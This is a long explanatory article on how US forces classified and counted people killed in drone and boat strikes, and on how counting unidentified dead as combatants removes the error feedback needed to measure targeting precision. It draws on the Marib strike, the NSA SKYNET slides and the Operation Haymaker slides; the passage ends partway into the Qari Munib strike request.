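# Missing error feedback when people killed in strikes are counted as enemy combatants

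## What it takes to find a targeting error

Before each strike, armed forces that fight insurgent or terrorist groups from the air have to decide which of the people they are watching are fighters. Fighters in these groups seldom wear uniforms, and the armed forces often don't know their names. The evidence comes from intercepted calls, phone locations, informants and drone video. A targeting classifier is any procedure that sorts people into "fighter" and "not a fighter" before a strike, whether by analysts' judgement or by a computer model's scores.

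All procedures for choosing strike targets make mistakes. The people who run one can measure and correct its mistakes only if somebody finds out afterwards who the dead were, and in several air campaigns since 2001 that often did not happen. Blast and fire destroyed the evidence, nobody from the attacking side visited the site, and officials reportedly recorded unidentified men as enemies. This kind of entry is a default label, meaning that it stands without confirmation unless something contradicts it. A counting rule tells officials what to enter when they do not know who a dead person was.

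### One strike, step by step

On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone destroyed a car in the Marib region of Yemen and killed the six men in it. Zenko describes the strike in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. After a year-long manhunt, informants and intercepted signals had led to Abu Ali al-Harithi, whom US officials considered a planner of the bombing of the warship USS Cole. His group left a compound in two cars, the men in one and the women in the other. An analyst who had listened to recordings of al-Harithi for years recognised his voice on a satellite phone call from the men's car.

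That settled the classification of one man, and the attackers in effect classified the other five by the car they sat in. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an unnamed US official said. The drone crew then received permission to fire and launched a single missile.

A 2013 Pentagon study, obtained by the news site The Intercept, describes the approval process for strikes in Yemen and Somalia by Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the headquarters for the US military's most secret raids and strikes. Intelligence staff built a case against a person and summarised it on a "baseball card". The card went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and the senior committees of the National Security Council to the president. Once the president approved, JSOC had 60 days to attack. The strike itself then needed the consent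 of the regional command, the US ambassador and the CIA station chief, any of whom could stop it. The attackers were supposed to have "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence and with nothing to contradict them.

All of that scrutiny happens before the strike. Afterward, the attacker conducts a battle damage assessment (BDA), its own review of what the strike hit and whom it harmed. Aerial video can show that a car burned and roughly how many people were in it, but identifying them usually requires access to bodies, documents, relatives or witnesses.

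The last step is recording who was killed. In the Marib case, one of the dead was Ahmed Hijazi, a US citizen and alleged al-Qaeda recruiter, and the CIA had not known that he was in the car. Four others remained unknown Yemenis. Zenko thinks it plausible that they were part of al-Harithi's plotting, but the Bush administration never presented evidence for it. The 2013 study contains a similar entry from a decade later, in April 2012, when JSOC tried to kill a man code-named Objective Rhodes, missed him, and killed two other people. The study lists the two as "enemies", while news accounts at the time reported three dead "militants". The study gives no numbers for civilian casualties and no example of bad intelligence leading to a mistaken killing, although it calls accurate identification a "critical" problem.

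### Strikes on people without names

*Why the U.S. Doesn't Always Know Who It's Killing in Drone Strikes* (Childress and Boghani, 2015), a report for the PBS programme Frontline, makes the usual distinction between targeted and signature strikes. In a targeted strike, officials have identified a specific person to kill. In a signature strike, they choose unidentified people for their behaviour or associations, such as armed men at a suspected camp or people in a convoy that looks like a Taliban commander's. The United States began signature strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and extended them to Yemen in 2012. Zenko counts the earlier Marib attack as the first signature strike. That stretches the term, since the attackers had identified al-Harithi by voice, but it fits how his companions were killed.

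Signature strikes are harder to assess than strikes on named people, after which reviewers doing battle damage assessment can at least check whether the target is dead. After a signature strike, they have no name to check against the bodies and may have little to go on except the features that prompted the attack.

One of those features is being a "military-age male" (MAM), US military shorthand for a man or older boy judged old enough to fight. Military doctrine does not define the term. Zenko notes that in parts of Afghanistan the related phrase "fighting-age males" covered everyone from fifteen to seventy, while *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, by the British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), puts the threshold at sixteen. The shorthand goes back at least to the Vietnam War. Colin Powell, later US secretary of state, recalled in his memoir that helicopter pilots there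 would fire in front of a suspicious-looking MAM and, if he moved, treat the movement as proof of hostile intent. AOAV objects that officials use the category twice, first to pick out targets and then to decide what the dead had been. Classifying the dead this way cannot correct mistakes made in picking the targets.

### Four possible outcomes

A person's classification and real status can combine in four ways. The table gives the usual name for each combination and the evidence a strike record can provide about it.

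| | Really a fighter | Really not a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| **Classified as a fighter** | True positive: in the record if attacked, but mixed with the cell to the right | False positive: in the record if attacked, but mixed with the cell to the left |
| **Classified as not a fighter** | False negative: no entry, though the person may turn up later in the fighting | True negative: no entry |

Telling the two upper cells apart takes ground truth, meaning the real status of a person established independently of the classification under test. With it, a force can calculate its precision, the share of people classified as fighters who really were fighters:

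precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

A body count gives, at best, the denominator of that fraction. For the Marib car the denominator is six, if one treats everyone in it as classified. Al-Harithi is one true positive. Hijazi is arguable, since he was an alleged recruiter but one US official described his death as "collateral damage". With Hijazi's status disputed and the other four men unknown, the precision of that strike could be anywhere from one in six to six in six, and only evidence about the men could narrow the range. There is even less data for the lower row of the table, because nobody bombs the people the classifier doesn't flag, so strikes provide no evidence of what those people were. Statisticians call data with this kind of gap selectively labelled.

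A bystander whose death the attackers foresaw and accepted is not a false positive, because nobody had classified him as a fighter. His death falls under a separate judgement about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify. But if officials later apply a rule that counts him as a combatant, his death enters the upper row as an apparent success.

The Intercept cites an estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal that 70 percent of collateral damage in Iraq and Afghanistan came from failed identification. That estimate can only be based on harm that somebody noticed.

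### Testing before use and feedback after use

A classifier can be evaluated by testing before use or by feedback after use. Testers run it on known fighters and known non-fighters to obtain a miss rate (the share of fighters it overlooks) and a false alarm rate (the share of non-fighters it flags). In the table, these are proportions down the columns. Feedback after use comes from finding out who the people flagged in the field were. It gives the proportion that matters to people under the drone, which is the share of flagged people who were fighters, shown along the table's upper row.

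The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran a test of the first sort on a model for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone metadata, the logs of where and how people use their phones. Its slides from June 2012, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe seven known cases, each a pair of phone and SIM identifiers. The analysts held out each pair in turn, trained the model on the rest, and tested whether it could tell the missing pair from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. Extra training data, taken from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", cut that to 0.008 percent. With only seven cases, each missed courier adds about 14 percentage points to the miss rate.

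The agency scanned roughly 55 million phones. At a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 people, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist* pointed out. At 0.008 percent, it would still wrongly flag 4,400. If the 55 million included 1,000 real couriers, a number chosen purely for illustration, the model would find 500 of them, so its precision would be about 0.5 percent at the first rate and 10 percent at the second.

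The analysts compared the model's selections from the full population with their own earlier suspicions. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already on the agency's list of surveillance targets, while random selection would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The overlap is some evidence that the model had found a pattern, but a list of suspects can't confirm that the model was right, and the overlap doesn't explain the other 479 phones. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the top scorer probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. The slide lists him as an employee of the broadcaster Al Jazeera and gives his number in a US database of suspected terrorists. A journalist who travels to meet militants may well have travel patterns similar to a courier's.

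Commentators disagree about how far algorithms chose the people killed in US strikes. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* starts from a former CIA and NSA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata" and suggests that many of the dead may have been innocent. The NSA's SKYNET slides do not connect any of the algorithm's scores to a strike. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, the statistician Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group said that the algorithm was good, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, thought it more likely that the model only advised human analysts, "or at least I would hope so". A companion set of slides, summarised in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), gives his view some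 support because the automated analysis in it leads into a stage called "analytic triage". Nobody outside the NSA seems to know whether the agency refined the model, dropped it or used it.

An analyst who picks out men on a video screen and a model that ranks phones both improve with feedback on which of their choices were wrong. If the record lists every unidentified dead man as an enemy, neither gets that feedback.

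Some targeting errors are discovered. In January 2015 the CIA struck a compound in Pakistan that it believed belonged to al-Qaeda, without knowing exactly who was inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama acknowledged the error in April and ordered a review, Childress and Boghani reported. The CIA had watched the site almost continuously and had been nearly certain that no hostages were there. The error was probably easier to discover because both men were foreigners whose governments had noticed they were missing. Human Rights Watch and the Open Society Foundations investigated a September 2012 strike in Yemen, according to The Intercept. That strike killed twelve civilians, three of them children, and no alleged militants. Yemen's government paid restitution, but the United States never offered an explanation.

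Feedback also takes staff. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme to a handful of people, although a memo giving Central Command's view had warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Pentagon may now revive part of the programme. Some reviews continue. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), the Pentagon has acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed more than 150 civilians, and it is still investigating 18 other incidents.

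### The legal rule for cases of doubt

Under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. This rule is in Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Because it is part of the definition of a civilian, and separate from the articles on how to conduct an attack, it applies to counting the dead as well as to attacking. A commander who is in doubt may not treat someone as a fighter, and an official who is still in doubt after the person's death may not count them as one. Every Casualty's *Victim status*, guidance for people who document war deaths, cites the article for classifying the dead. Judges also cited it in a judgment excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, when deciding whether the victims of an attack had been civilians.

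The treaty was written for wars between states, and the United States has not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Civilian person* includes the doubt rule in its definition of civilians for international conflicts. For conflicts with armed groups, it defines civilians as everyone outside the state's forces and the organised armed groups. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained no presumption of civilian status. One reason it gave, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, was that irregular fighters might exploit such a presumption, putting civilians at greater risk. According to Lawfare, the 2023 edition reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. The presumption applies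 to the decision to strike, but its wording does not specify how to record the dead.

For drone strikes, officials reportedly used the opposite default, counting military-age men in the strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The four unknown Yemenis in the Marib car would be combatants under that rule and civilians under Article 50(1). The legal default exists to protect people, and it is no better as a measurement. A force that counted every unknown as a civilian would overstate its errors, just as the reported rule understates them. To estimate precision, an analyst needs a third category, "unknown", and the number of dead in it.

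## How the United States counted men killed by drones and in boat strikes

In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times described the rule for counting people killed in drone strikes in an article on President Obama's "kill list". Several administration officials had told them that the government "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless "explicit intelligence" proves them innocent after their deaths.

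The words "in effect" suggest a practice more than a written rule. ProPublica pointed out the following week that nobody outside the government knew whether it covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's. Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was not aware of any change in how officials counted bodies. The practice may have been old, since a report archived by Airwars, a British group that tracks harm from air strikes, traces it to the Bush administration.

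Obama was angry to learn that the first drone strike of his presidency had killed innocent Pakistanis, according to the Huffington Post's (2012) account of the Times article. The CIA switched to smaller munitions. Obama also asked to decide personally on any strike for which the agency lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die, according to the passage reproduced in Law in Action's *The Kill List and Body Count*. Becker and Shane thought that the counting method did little to constrain him. If planners used the same definition as those counting the dead, a group of five unidentified men would contain no civilians by that definition, and a strike on them would meet the standard without anyone checking who they were.

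The method also helps explain why official counts of civilian deaths were so low. In June 2011 John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that for nearly a year there had not been "a single collateral death". A senior official told the Times that civilian deaths from drones in Pakistan under Obama were in the "single digits". ProPublica noted that independent organisations' counts ranged from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high triple digits with Yemen and Somalia included.

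Some officials were troubled enough to take their concerns to the White House. The Intercept describes them as CIA officials, but the Times article placed them elsewhere in the administration. One called the method "guilt by association" and said it had produced "deceptive" estimates. This official objected to the reasoning that if a strike killed seven men, all seven must have been militants, and said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

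### When being near a suspect is evidence

The White House declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked about the article, but an official defended the reasoning anonymously. If fighting-age men are in a house where the government knows people are making explosives or plotting an attack, the official said, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that effort". The official argued that these were remote places and paranoid organisations that would not let a stranger in, and said, "If you're there with them, they know you, they trust you."

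For some places this is a good argument. Presence is evidence to the extent that fighters are likelier than other men to be there, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds that a man found there is a fighter = odds before knowing where he was × (chance that a fighter would be there ÷ chance that another man would be there)

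Suppose, for illustration, that one man in twenty in a district is a fighter. If fighters are 100 times as likely as other men to be inside a bomb workshop, a man found there has an 84 percent chance of being a fighter. If they are only twice as likely as other men to be at a certain roadside restaurant, the chance for a man found there is under 10 percent. For a man found in a family house where a commander is spending the night, the chance is probably closer to the restaurant figure, because the hosts' sons and neighbours have their own reasons to be there.

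In the example, the official also assumes that the government knows what is going on in the house. In a signature strike, the government infers this from what people appear to be doing. State Department officials complained that the CIA seemed to take any "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp, according to the Times article as the ACLU quotes it. If analysts are wrong about the camp, being near it is not evidence that anyone is a militant, and they are wrong about all three men at once.

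People can be in an al-Qaeda compound because they are prisoners, not only because al-Qaeda trusts them. In January 2015, the CIA killed two hostages whom al-Qaeda was holding in one of its compounds.

Even where presence is strong evidence that a man is a fighter, an attacker who has used it to decide on a strike can't use it again to check that strike. Every man killed was in the strike zone, so his presence there can't distinguish a good strike from a bad one. On the figures above, about 84 of every 100 men killed in places like the workshop would have been fighters, compared with about 10 of every 100 killed in places like the restaurant. Under the reported counting rule, officials would record 100 combatants in both cases, whatever the true numbers were. To check the strikes, they would need independent evidence of who the dead were, such as an intercepted call in which the group mourned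 its dead.

The rule allowed such information to be used only to clear a man, so a strike that no one investigated counted as a complete success.

### The denials and the official figures

A year after the article, the White House published a summary of its policy on the use of force outside war zones. In the summary, the administration stated that males of military age may be non-combatants, and denied that it considered all such men near a target to be combatants. Woods (2013), reporting for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit newsroom, called this passage a possible "major sea-change". Ben Emmerson, the UN investigator on drone strikes, welcomed the summary and said it disposed of "a number of myths", including the idea that the United States could treat all military-aged males as legitimate targets.

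Read literally, the denial is compatible with the Times report. Becker and Shane had described a rule with an exception, so some military-age males would count as non-combatants under that rule too. A person's presence at a particular site also still mattered. At a background briefing that week, a journalist asked whether the administration had classed three US citizens whom drones had killed unintentionally as collateral damage or as guilty by association. A senior official answered that some people "are present at al Qaeda and associated forces facilities" and are therefore subject to lethal action, while other cases were tragic civilian deaths.

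The Director of National Intelligence issued a stronger denial in July 2016 in the *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, which contains the first official totals for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The director repeated the 2013 wording on military-age males and added that the figure for non-combatants includes deaths with "an insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant". This counting rule is the opposite of what the Times had reported. It agrees with the doubt rule in Article 50(1), which Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) also apply when they count the dead in *Rethinking the Drone War*.

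A second summary, the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes*, covers one more year. The table gives the figures from both summaries and the percentages calculated from them.

| | January 2009 to December 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 473 | 53 |
| Combatants killed | 2,372–2,581 | 431–441 |
| Non-combatants killed | 64–116 | 1 |
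| Non-combatants as a share of the dead | 2.4–4.7% | 0.2% |
| Non-combatants killed, by outside estimates | just over 200 to just over 900 | no discrepancy, according to the director |

If officials applied the 2016 rule to every death, they had enough evidence to classify at least 95 percent of the dead as combatants. That is a very high rate for strikes in what the director called "non-permissive environments", where he acknowledged "inherent limitations" on establishing who had died. The main question is therefore how much evidence counted as a "sufficient basis", and neither summary contains an answer.

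The first summary does give examples of what analysts might consider: whether a man did the work of a soldier for the group, gave or carried out orders, or acted in ways that showed he was integrated into it. These are sensible tests, but the list is open-ended and doesn't rule out considering a man's presence at a suspect site. The definition of a non-combatant also excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The US government judges who is targetable, and it had normally done so before firing. A reviewer who accepts that judgement has no reason to reclassify the dead man.

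There are at least three ways to reconcile the 2012 report with the 2016 summary. The Times's sources may have exaggerated, the administration may have changed its practice around 2013, or analysts may have seldom judged a death doubtful, so that the rule for doubtful cases rarely applied. The published figures are consistent with all three explanations because they give only one total for seven years and several countries, without a list of strikes. The director did not say whether reviewers had re-examined the early strikes.

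The director gave three reasons why his figures differed from those of outside groups. First, the government has secret intelligence, which may show that a man others count as a civilian belonged to an armed group. Second, its reviewers combine video, informants, intercepts and the accounts of local officials from before, during and after a strike. Third, terrorist organisations plant false stories in the local press, on which some outside estimates rely. Each reason could plausibly account for part of the difference. But outsiders can't test the first two without seeing the evidence for particular strikes, and the director stated that his summary did not deal with specific incidents. Evidence gathered before a strike may also be the same evidence that led to it.

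The summary for 2016, which lists a single non-combatant death, is even more favourable and harder to assess. The government reported no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from non-governmental organisations, but it decided which reporting was credible. The wording also loosened, from a non-combatant figure that "includes" doubtful cases in the first summary to one that "can include" them in the second.

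In July 2016, Obama issued an executive order requiring these summaries every year, but only two were published. The Trump administration published no figures for 2017, and in March 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement. A separate law still required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths to Congress, but that law does not apply to the CIA.

### How much depends on the unknown dead

The outside estimates also have weaknesses. Most of the strikes in Pakistan hit the tribal areas along the Afghan border, which few journalists could reach. Noor Behram, a photographer from the region, said that reporters "don't go to the spot" and rely on unnamed Pakistani intelligence officials. The Intercept draws his account from profiles in the Guardian and the New Yorker. Behram began photographing attack sites in June 2007, after an attack on a supposed training camp. Newspapers had reported that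 al-Qaeda-linked militants died there, but he found charred and torn women's clothing. Over the following years he photographed about a hundred more sites in North Waziristan.

Behram learned from editors that if a missile killed a fruit seller, the man's long hair and beard were enough for the press to take him for a militant. He therefore concentrated on photographing dead children, whose status nobody could dispute. His choice was reasonable, but it meant that one of the few people who visited the sites paid the least attention to adult men, whose classification was most in question. Behram guessed that for every 10 to 15 people killed, "maybe they get one militant". He went where he had heard of civilian deaths, so his guess can't be treated as a rate.

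Groups that count the dead from news reports rely on the reports' sources to say who was a militant. If an anonymous official says that a strike killed six militants and no reporter visits the site, the groups count six militants. This can understate civilian deaths. The director of national intelligence was worried about the opposite error, false stories that inflate civilian deaths, and the outside estimates contain an unknown amount of both errors.

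New America, a Washington think tank, tallied the Pakistan strikes from press reports. Figures attributed to it list at least 258 civilians killed and, in a separate column, 198 "unknown" dead. The minimum civilian toll stays at 258 if all the unknowns count as combatants, but rises to 456 if they all count as civilians, as the legal rule for cases of doubt requires.

The official totals have no such column, but we can calculate how many labels would have to change to close the gap. If the government and the outside groups are counting the same deaths, moving between 3 and 6 percent of the official combatants into the non-combatant column would raise non-combatant deaths to 200, the bottom of the outside range. Reaching 900, the top of the range, would require moving about a third. A small number of men counted as combatants on presence alone would therefore be enough to explain the gap with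 the lowest outside estimate. The highest estimate implies that either officials or outside groups were wrong about the dead on a huge scale.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that available records identified fewer than 4 percent of the people killed in Pakistan as named members of al-Qaeda. The rest were not all civilians, since the strikes also targeted the Taliban and allied groups, and a fighter can die without journalists learning his name. But so few names are hard to reconcile with US Secretary of State John Kerry's claim the year before that the strikes were aimed only at "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level".

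The summaries count men whom analysts mistook for fighters together with bystanders whose deaths the attackers had accepted, so even a perfect count of non-combatants would not be enough to calculate the precision of the targeting.

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of smuggling drugs. The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. It relies on a secret legal opinion that classifies suspected traffickers from a secret list of groups as enemy combatants. After a strike on 30 November 2026, Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* reported at least 249 people killed and 81 vessels destroyed, based on official announcements and a CNN analysis of search and rescue efforts. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling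 boat in Caribbean Sea* reports at least 246 deaths.

Small differences like this may come from people lost at sea. The Independent's *US confirms 126 deaths linked to strikes on alleged drug boats* reports that the military's total in January 2026 included 116 people killed outright and ten presumed dead because searchers could not find them. Eight of the ten had jumped overboard during an attack on 30 December.

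The military labels the dead almost immediately. In February, the day after striking three boats, US Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, announced that "Eleven male narco-terrorists were killed during these actions" (Bertrand, 2026, *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes*). The command gave the number of dead on each boat but no names.

The label "narco-terrorist" implies a factual claim, that the person was moving drugs for a listed group, and a legal claim, that this makes him a combatant. Many specialists in the law of war reject the legal claim. On their view, a smuggler is a civilian suspected of a crime, so everyone aboard was a false positive even if the boats were carrying cocaine. The discussion below concerns the factual claim, which evidence could in principle settle.

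At a closed briefing on 30 October 2025, Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they did not know the identities of everyone the military had killed in its boat strikes. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman who attended and calls the strikes murder, described the briefing in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing* (2025). The officials said they did not need to identify the people on a boat before striking it and only had to "show a connection" to a listed organisation or an affiliate. They also said they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they did not have enough evidence.

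A month later the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, told reporters the opposite. "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are," she said, adding that every person hit on a drug boat had been a narco-terrorist. The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) contrasts her statement with the accounts of seven government officials, who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, asked Wilson to bring the proof to Congress. Wilson did not respond to The Intercept's questions about it.

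The two positions are less contradictory if "who these people are" means what kind of people they are. Intelligence might link a boat to a cartel without identifying anyone aboard. In that case, the label is based on the boat, and people get it just by being aboard, much like the men in the house in the official's 2012 example.

The first strike shows how that inference can go wrong. It killed 11 people, while almost all the later ones killed between one and four. Officials and lawmakers wondered why smugglers would fill a boat with people instead of drugs. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer of the Joint Staff suggested in a classified briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking. The suggestion is reported second-hand and may be wrong, but the officer could hardly have raised it if intelligence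 had confirmed the identity of all 11. Two people who survived the first missile might have been able to explain why so many were aboard, but a follow-up strike killed them as they clung to the wreckage.

Strikes at sea are hard to check afterwards. The Washington Post (2025) investigated an attack of 16 October 2025 on a semi-submersible, a low craft that smugglers use because it is hard to spot. Two of the four men aboard survived. Trump called them terrorists and said they would go home "for detention and prosecution". Police in Ecuador were waiting at the airport to arrest one of them, Andrés Fernando Tufiño, but the Americans handed over no drugs, phones, location records, video or intelligence. Ecuadorian prosecutors need a sample of the drugs to charge a suspect whom a foreign government has picked up, and any drugs were now on the seabed. Tufiño was free within hours. According to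 CBS News' *Ecuador releases survivor of U.S. strike on alleged "narco sub"*, the attorney general's office found no evidence that he had committed a crime. Colombia released the other survivor, who had a brain injury, and closed its investigation.

Their release is weak evidence that they were innocent. Tufiño had already served more than three years in a US prison for a cocaine conspiracy, and a senior Ecuadorian police officer said that nobody takes a vessel like that out to sea for fun. *He survived a US military boat strike*, by Culver, Alvarado and colleagues, reports that his family said he was a fisherman, and he may well have been both a fisherman and a smuggler. Two officials told the Post that the US personnel who tracked the vessel had assessed that it was bound for Europe. By that assessment, any drugs aboard were not on their way to the United States.

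Tufiño's earlier case shows what investigators can learn when a boat is intercepted instead of struck. In 2020 the US Coast Guard intercepted a speedboat he commanded, which was carrying more than a ton of cocaine. Investigators recovered satellite phones, mobile phones, location devices and the markings on the packages, and he pleaded guilty. The 2025 strike killed two men and left no evidence that a prosecutor could use, and the two survivors were freed.

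Few people have survived to be questioned. By December 2026 the military had reported at least 26 survivors, according to Scripps News. US forces briefly held at least three of them before sending them home, and searchers did not find the other 23, who are probably dead. The United States had not put any survivor on trial by March 2026. That month, The Maritime Executive's *One Survivor of Latest U.S. Strike on Suspected Drug Smuggling Boat* (2026) reported that the Coast Guard had handed one survivor and two bodies to Costa Rica. Recovered bodies can help investigators identify the dead.

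Lawsuits may reveal more information. The families of two Trinidadian men have sued over their deaths, and Ecuadorian fishermen who say they survived an attack have also sued. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), an item on a minor website, reports that Ecuador's navy had inspected the fishermen's boat hours before the attack and found no contraband. If true, this would be one of the few cases in which someone had searched a boat before a strike.

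AP's *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its six-phase targeting cycle. The cycle's last phase is an assessment of the results. The review does not cover the legality of the strikes.

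## Operation Haymaker: who was recorded as an enemy killed in action

Armed forces seldom publish assessments of their results, but leaked slides contain some for an earlier campaign, Operation Haymaker. Most of the slides cover January 2012 to February 2013, when JSOC was hunting members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Kunar and Nuristan, two mountainous provinces in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* (October 2015) describes the slides and quotes the anonymous intelligence source who provided them.

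US troops were leaving the area, and several helicopters had crashed there over the years. JSOC turned to drones to avoid the danger of more ground raids, according to Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle*, an excerpt from his book on the war in the Pech valley. An informant or an intercepted signal would locate a militant, and aircraft would follow him and lock on to his phone. The best cameras could show a limp or the colour of a vest, but not a face. If the man disappeared into a building or a forest, the crews might have to start again.

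The source told The Intercept that every Haymaker mission began as an attempt to find one particular person, so the strikes were not signature strikes in the usual sense. But the missiles also killed people near the target, whom nobody had necessarily investigated, and the military had to record those deaths under some category.

### Twenty-seven raids and twenty-seven airstrikes

One slide compares raids and airstrikes over five months in 2012, when the campaign was most intense. A "jackpot" is the killing or capture of the mission's target, and EKIA stands for "enemy killed in action". The last row is calculated from the others.

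| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155, all labelled EKIA |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |
| Jackpots as a share of people captured or killed | 21% | 11–12% |

The slide's success rate appears to be the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, since 13 ÷ 27 is 48 percent and 19 ÷ 27 is 70 percent. This calculation leaves out the number of other people killed, so a strike that killed the target alone and a strike that killed him with ten others would each count as one success. Airstrikes did better than raids on this measure, but raids did better on the share of people captured or killed who were the intended target.

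Airstrikes killed nearly six people per mission on average. The table does not show whether the 155 deaths include the 19 jackpots. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* assumes they do and subtracts the 19, leaving 136 people who were not targets. If the jackpots were counted separately, 174 people died and 155 of them were not targets. Either way, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not targets.

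At least eight of the 27 airstrikes produced no jackpot. The slide does not give the number of people killed in those eight, but none of them would have been the target. The people killed might still have been fighters if the target had been with them and escaped, but if he had never been there, the military had lost its main reason for thinking they were. Both kinds of strike count as failures in the success rate, but the table still lists the dead as enemies.

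Another chart gives totals for 14 months: 219 people killed in airstrikes and about 35 jackpots. (The Intercept calls 35 a maximum in one passage and a minimum in another.) Subtracting the five intense months leaves 64 deaths and about 16 jackpots, or four deaths per jackpot, compared with eight during the intense period. Perhaps the military was willing to strike on weaker evidence or to hit larger groups when it was striking more often. A few strikes on large gatherings could also have produced the difference. Telling these explanations apart would require figures for each strike.

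### How the military applied the EKIA label

According to the source, staff labelled a dead person EKIA unless evidence showed that he was not a military-age male or not an "unlawful enemy combatant". Without such evidence, the source said, "there is no question". The rule closely resembles the one that officials described to the New York Times in 2012. Common Dreams (2015) quoted the source as saying that anyone near the target was "guilty by association", a phrase that one of those officials had also used.

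The source thought staff might also label women and children EKIA, but that the dead in Haymaker were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys. He said JSOC would have intelligence that its target might be in a group and would go through with the strike.

The slides contain the label but apparently not the rule for applying it, so the explanation for Haymaker depends on this one man. He was probably Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst. The *Indictment* (2019) against Hale places him with a special operations task force at Bagram Airfield from March to August 2012, which overlaps with the intense months of Haymaker. He pleaded guilty in 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison* states that he gave a reporter or the reporter's news outlet at least 17 documents, which the outlet published in whole or in part.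 The department did not name the outlet and The Intercept does not comment on its sources, but The Dissenter's *Daniel Hale Pens Letter For Judge* reports that the recipient was Jeremy Scahill, one of The Intercept's founders.

In that letter, Hale wrote first-hand and under his own name that when civilians could plausibly have been present, the dead were "nearly always designated enemies killed in action unless proven otherwise". But if Hale was also the source in 2015, both accounts come from the same person, and the officials who spoke to the Times remain the only independent support for what he described.

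The documents themselves are less in doubt. Prosecutors treated the leaked material as real, and it included a secret slide on the "effects" of a military campaign against al-Qaeda, according to SecurityWeek, a description that fits one of the Haymaker slides. The US special operations command in Afghanistan did not dispute the figures when The Intercept sent it questions, but it declined to comment because the campaign was still classified.

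Hale's letter also gives an example of how staff judged a target's companions before a strike. Days after he arrived, he watched an attack on armed men brewing tea around a campfire in Paktika, a province outside the Haymaker area. One man was a suspected Taliban member, identified by the phone in his pocket. The others were suspected because they were armed, of military age and sitting with him. Hale's lawyers argued that a young man with a Kalashnikov in a field might be a fighter or a farmer protecting his family (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Under the labelling rule Hale described, a farmer killed at the campfire would be recorded as an EKIA unless someone produced evidence that he was not a fighter, and the military had no obvious way to get that evidence.

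### The strike on Qari Munib

The leaked documents include both the request to kill one man and the report of the strike. On 30 October 2012 the military prepared a "Request for Kinetic Strike Approval" for Qari Munib, whom it described as a Taliban subcommander in the Pech district of Kunar. The request required analysts to match him to intercepted signals, hold him on live video and identify him visually within 24 hours of the strike. The risk to bystanders also had to be low. A coloured bar at the bottom, titled "Confidence Level", was marked between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten.

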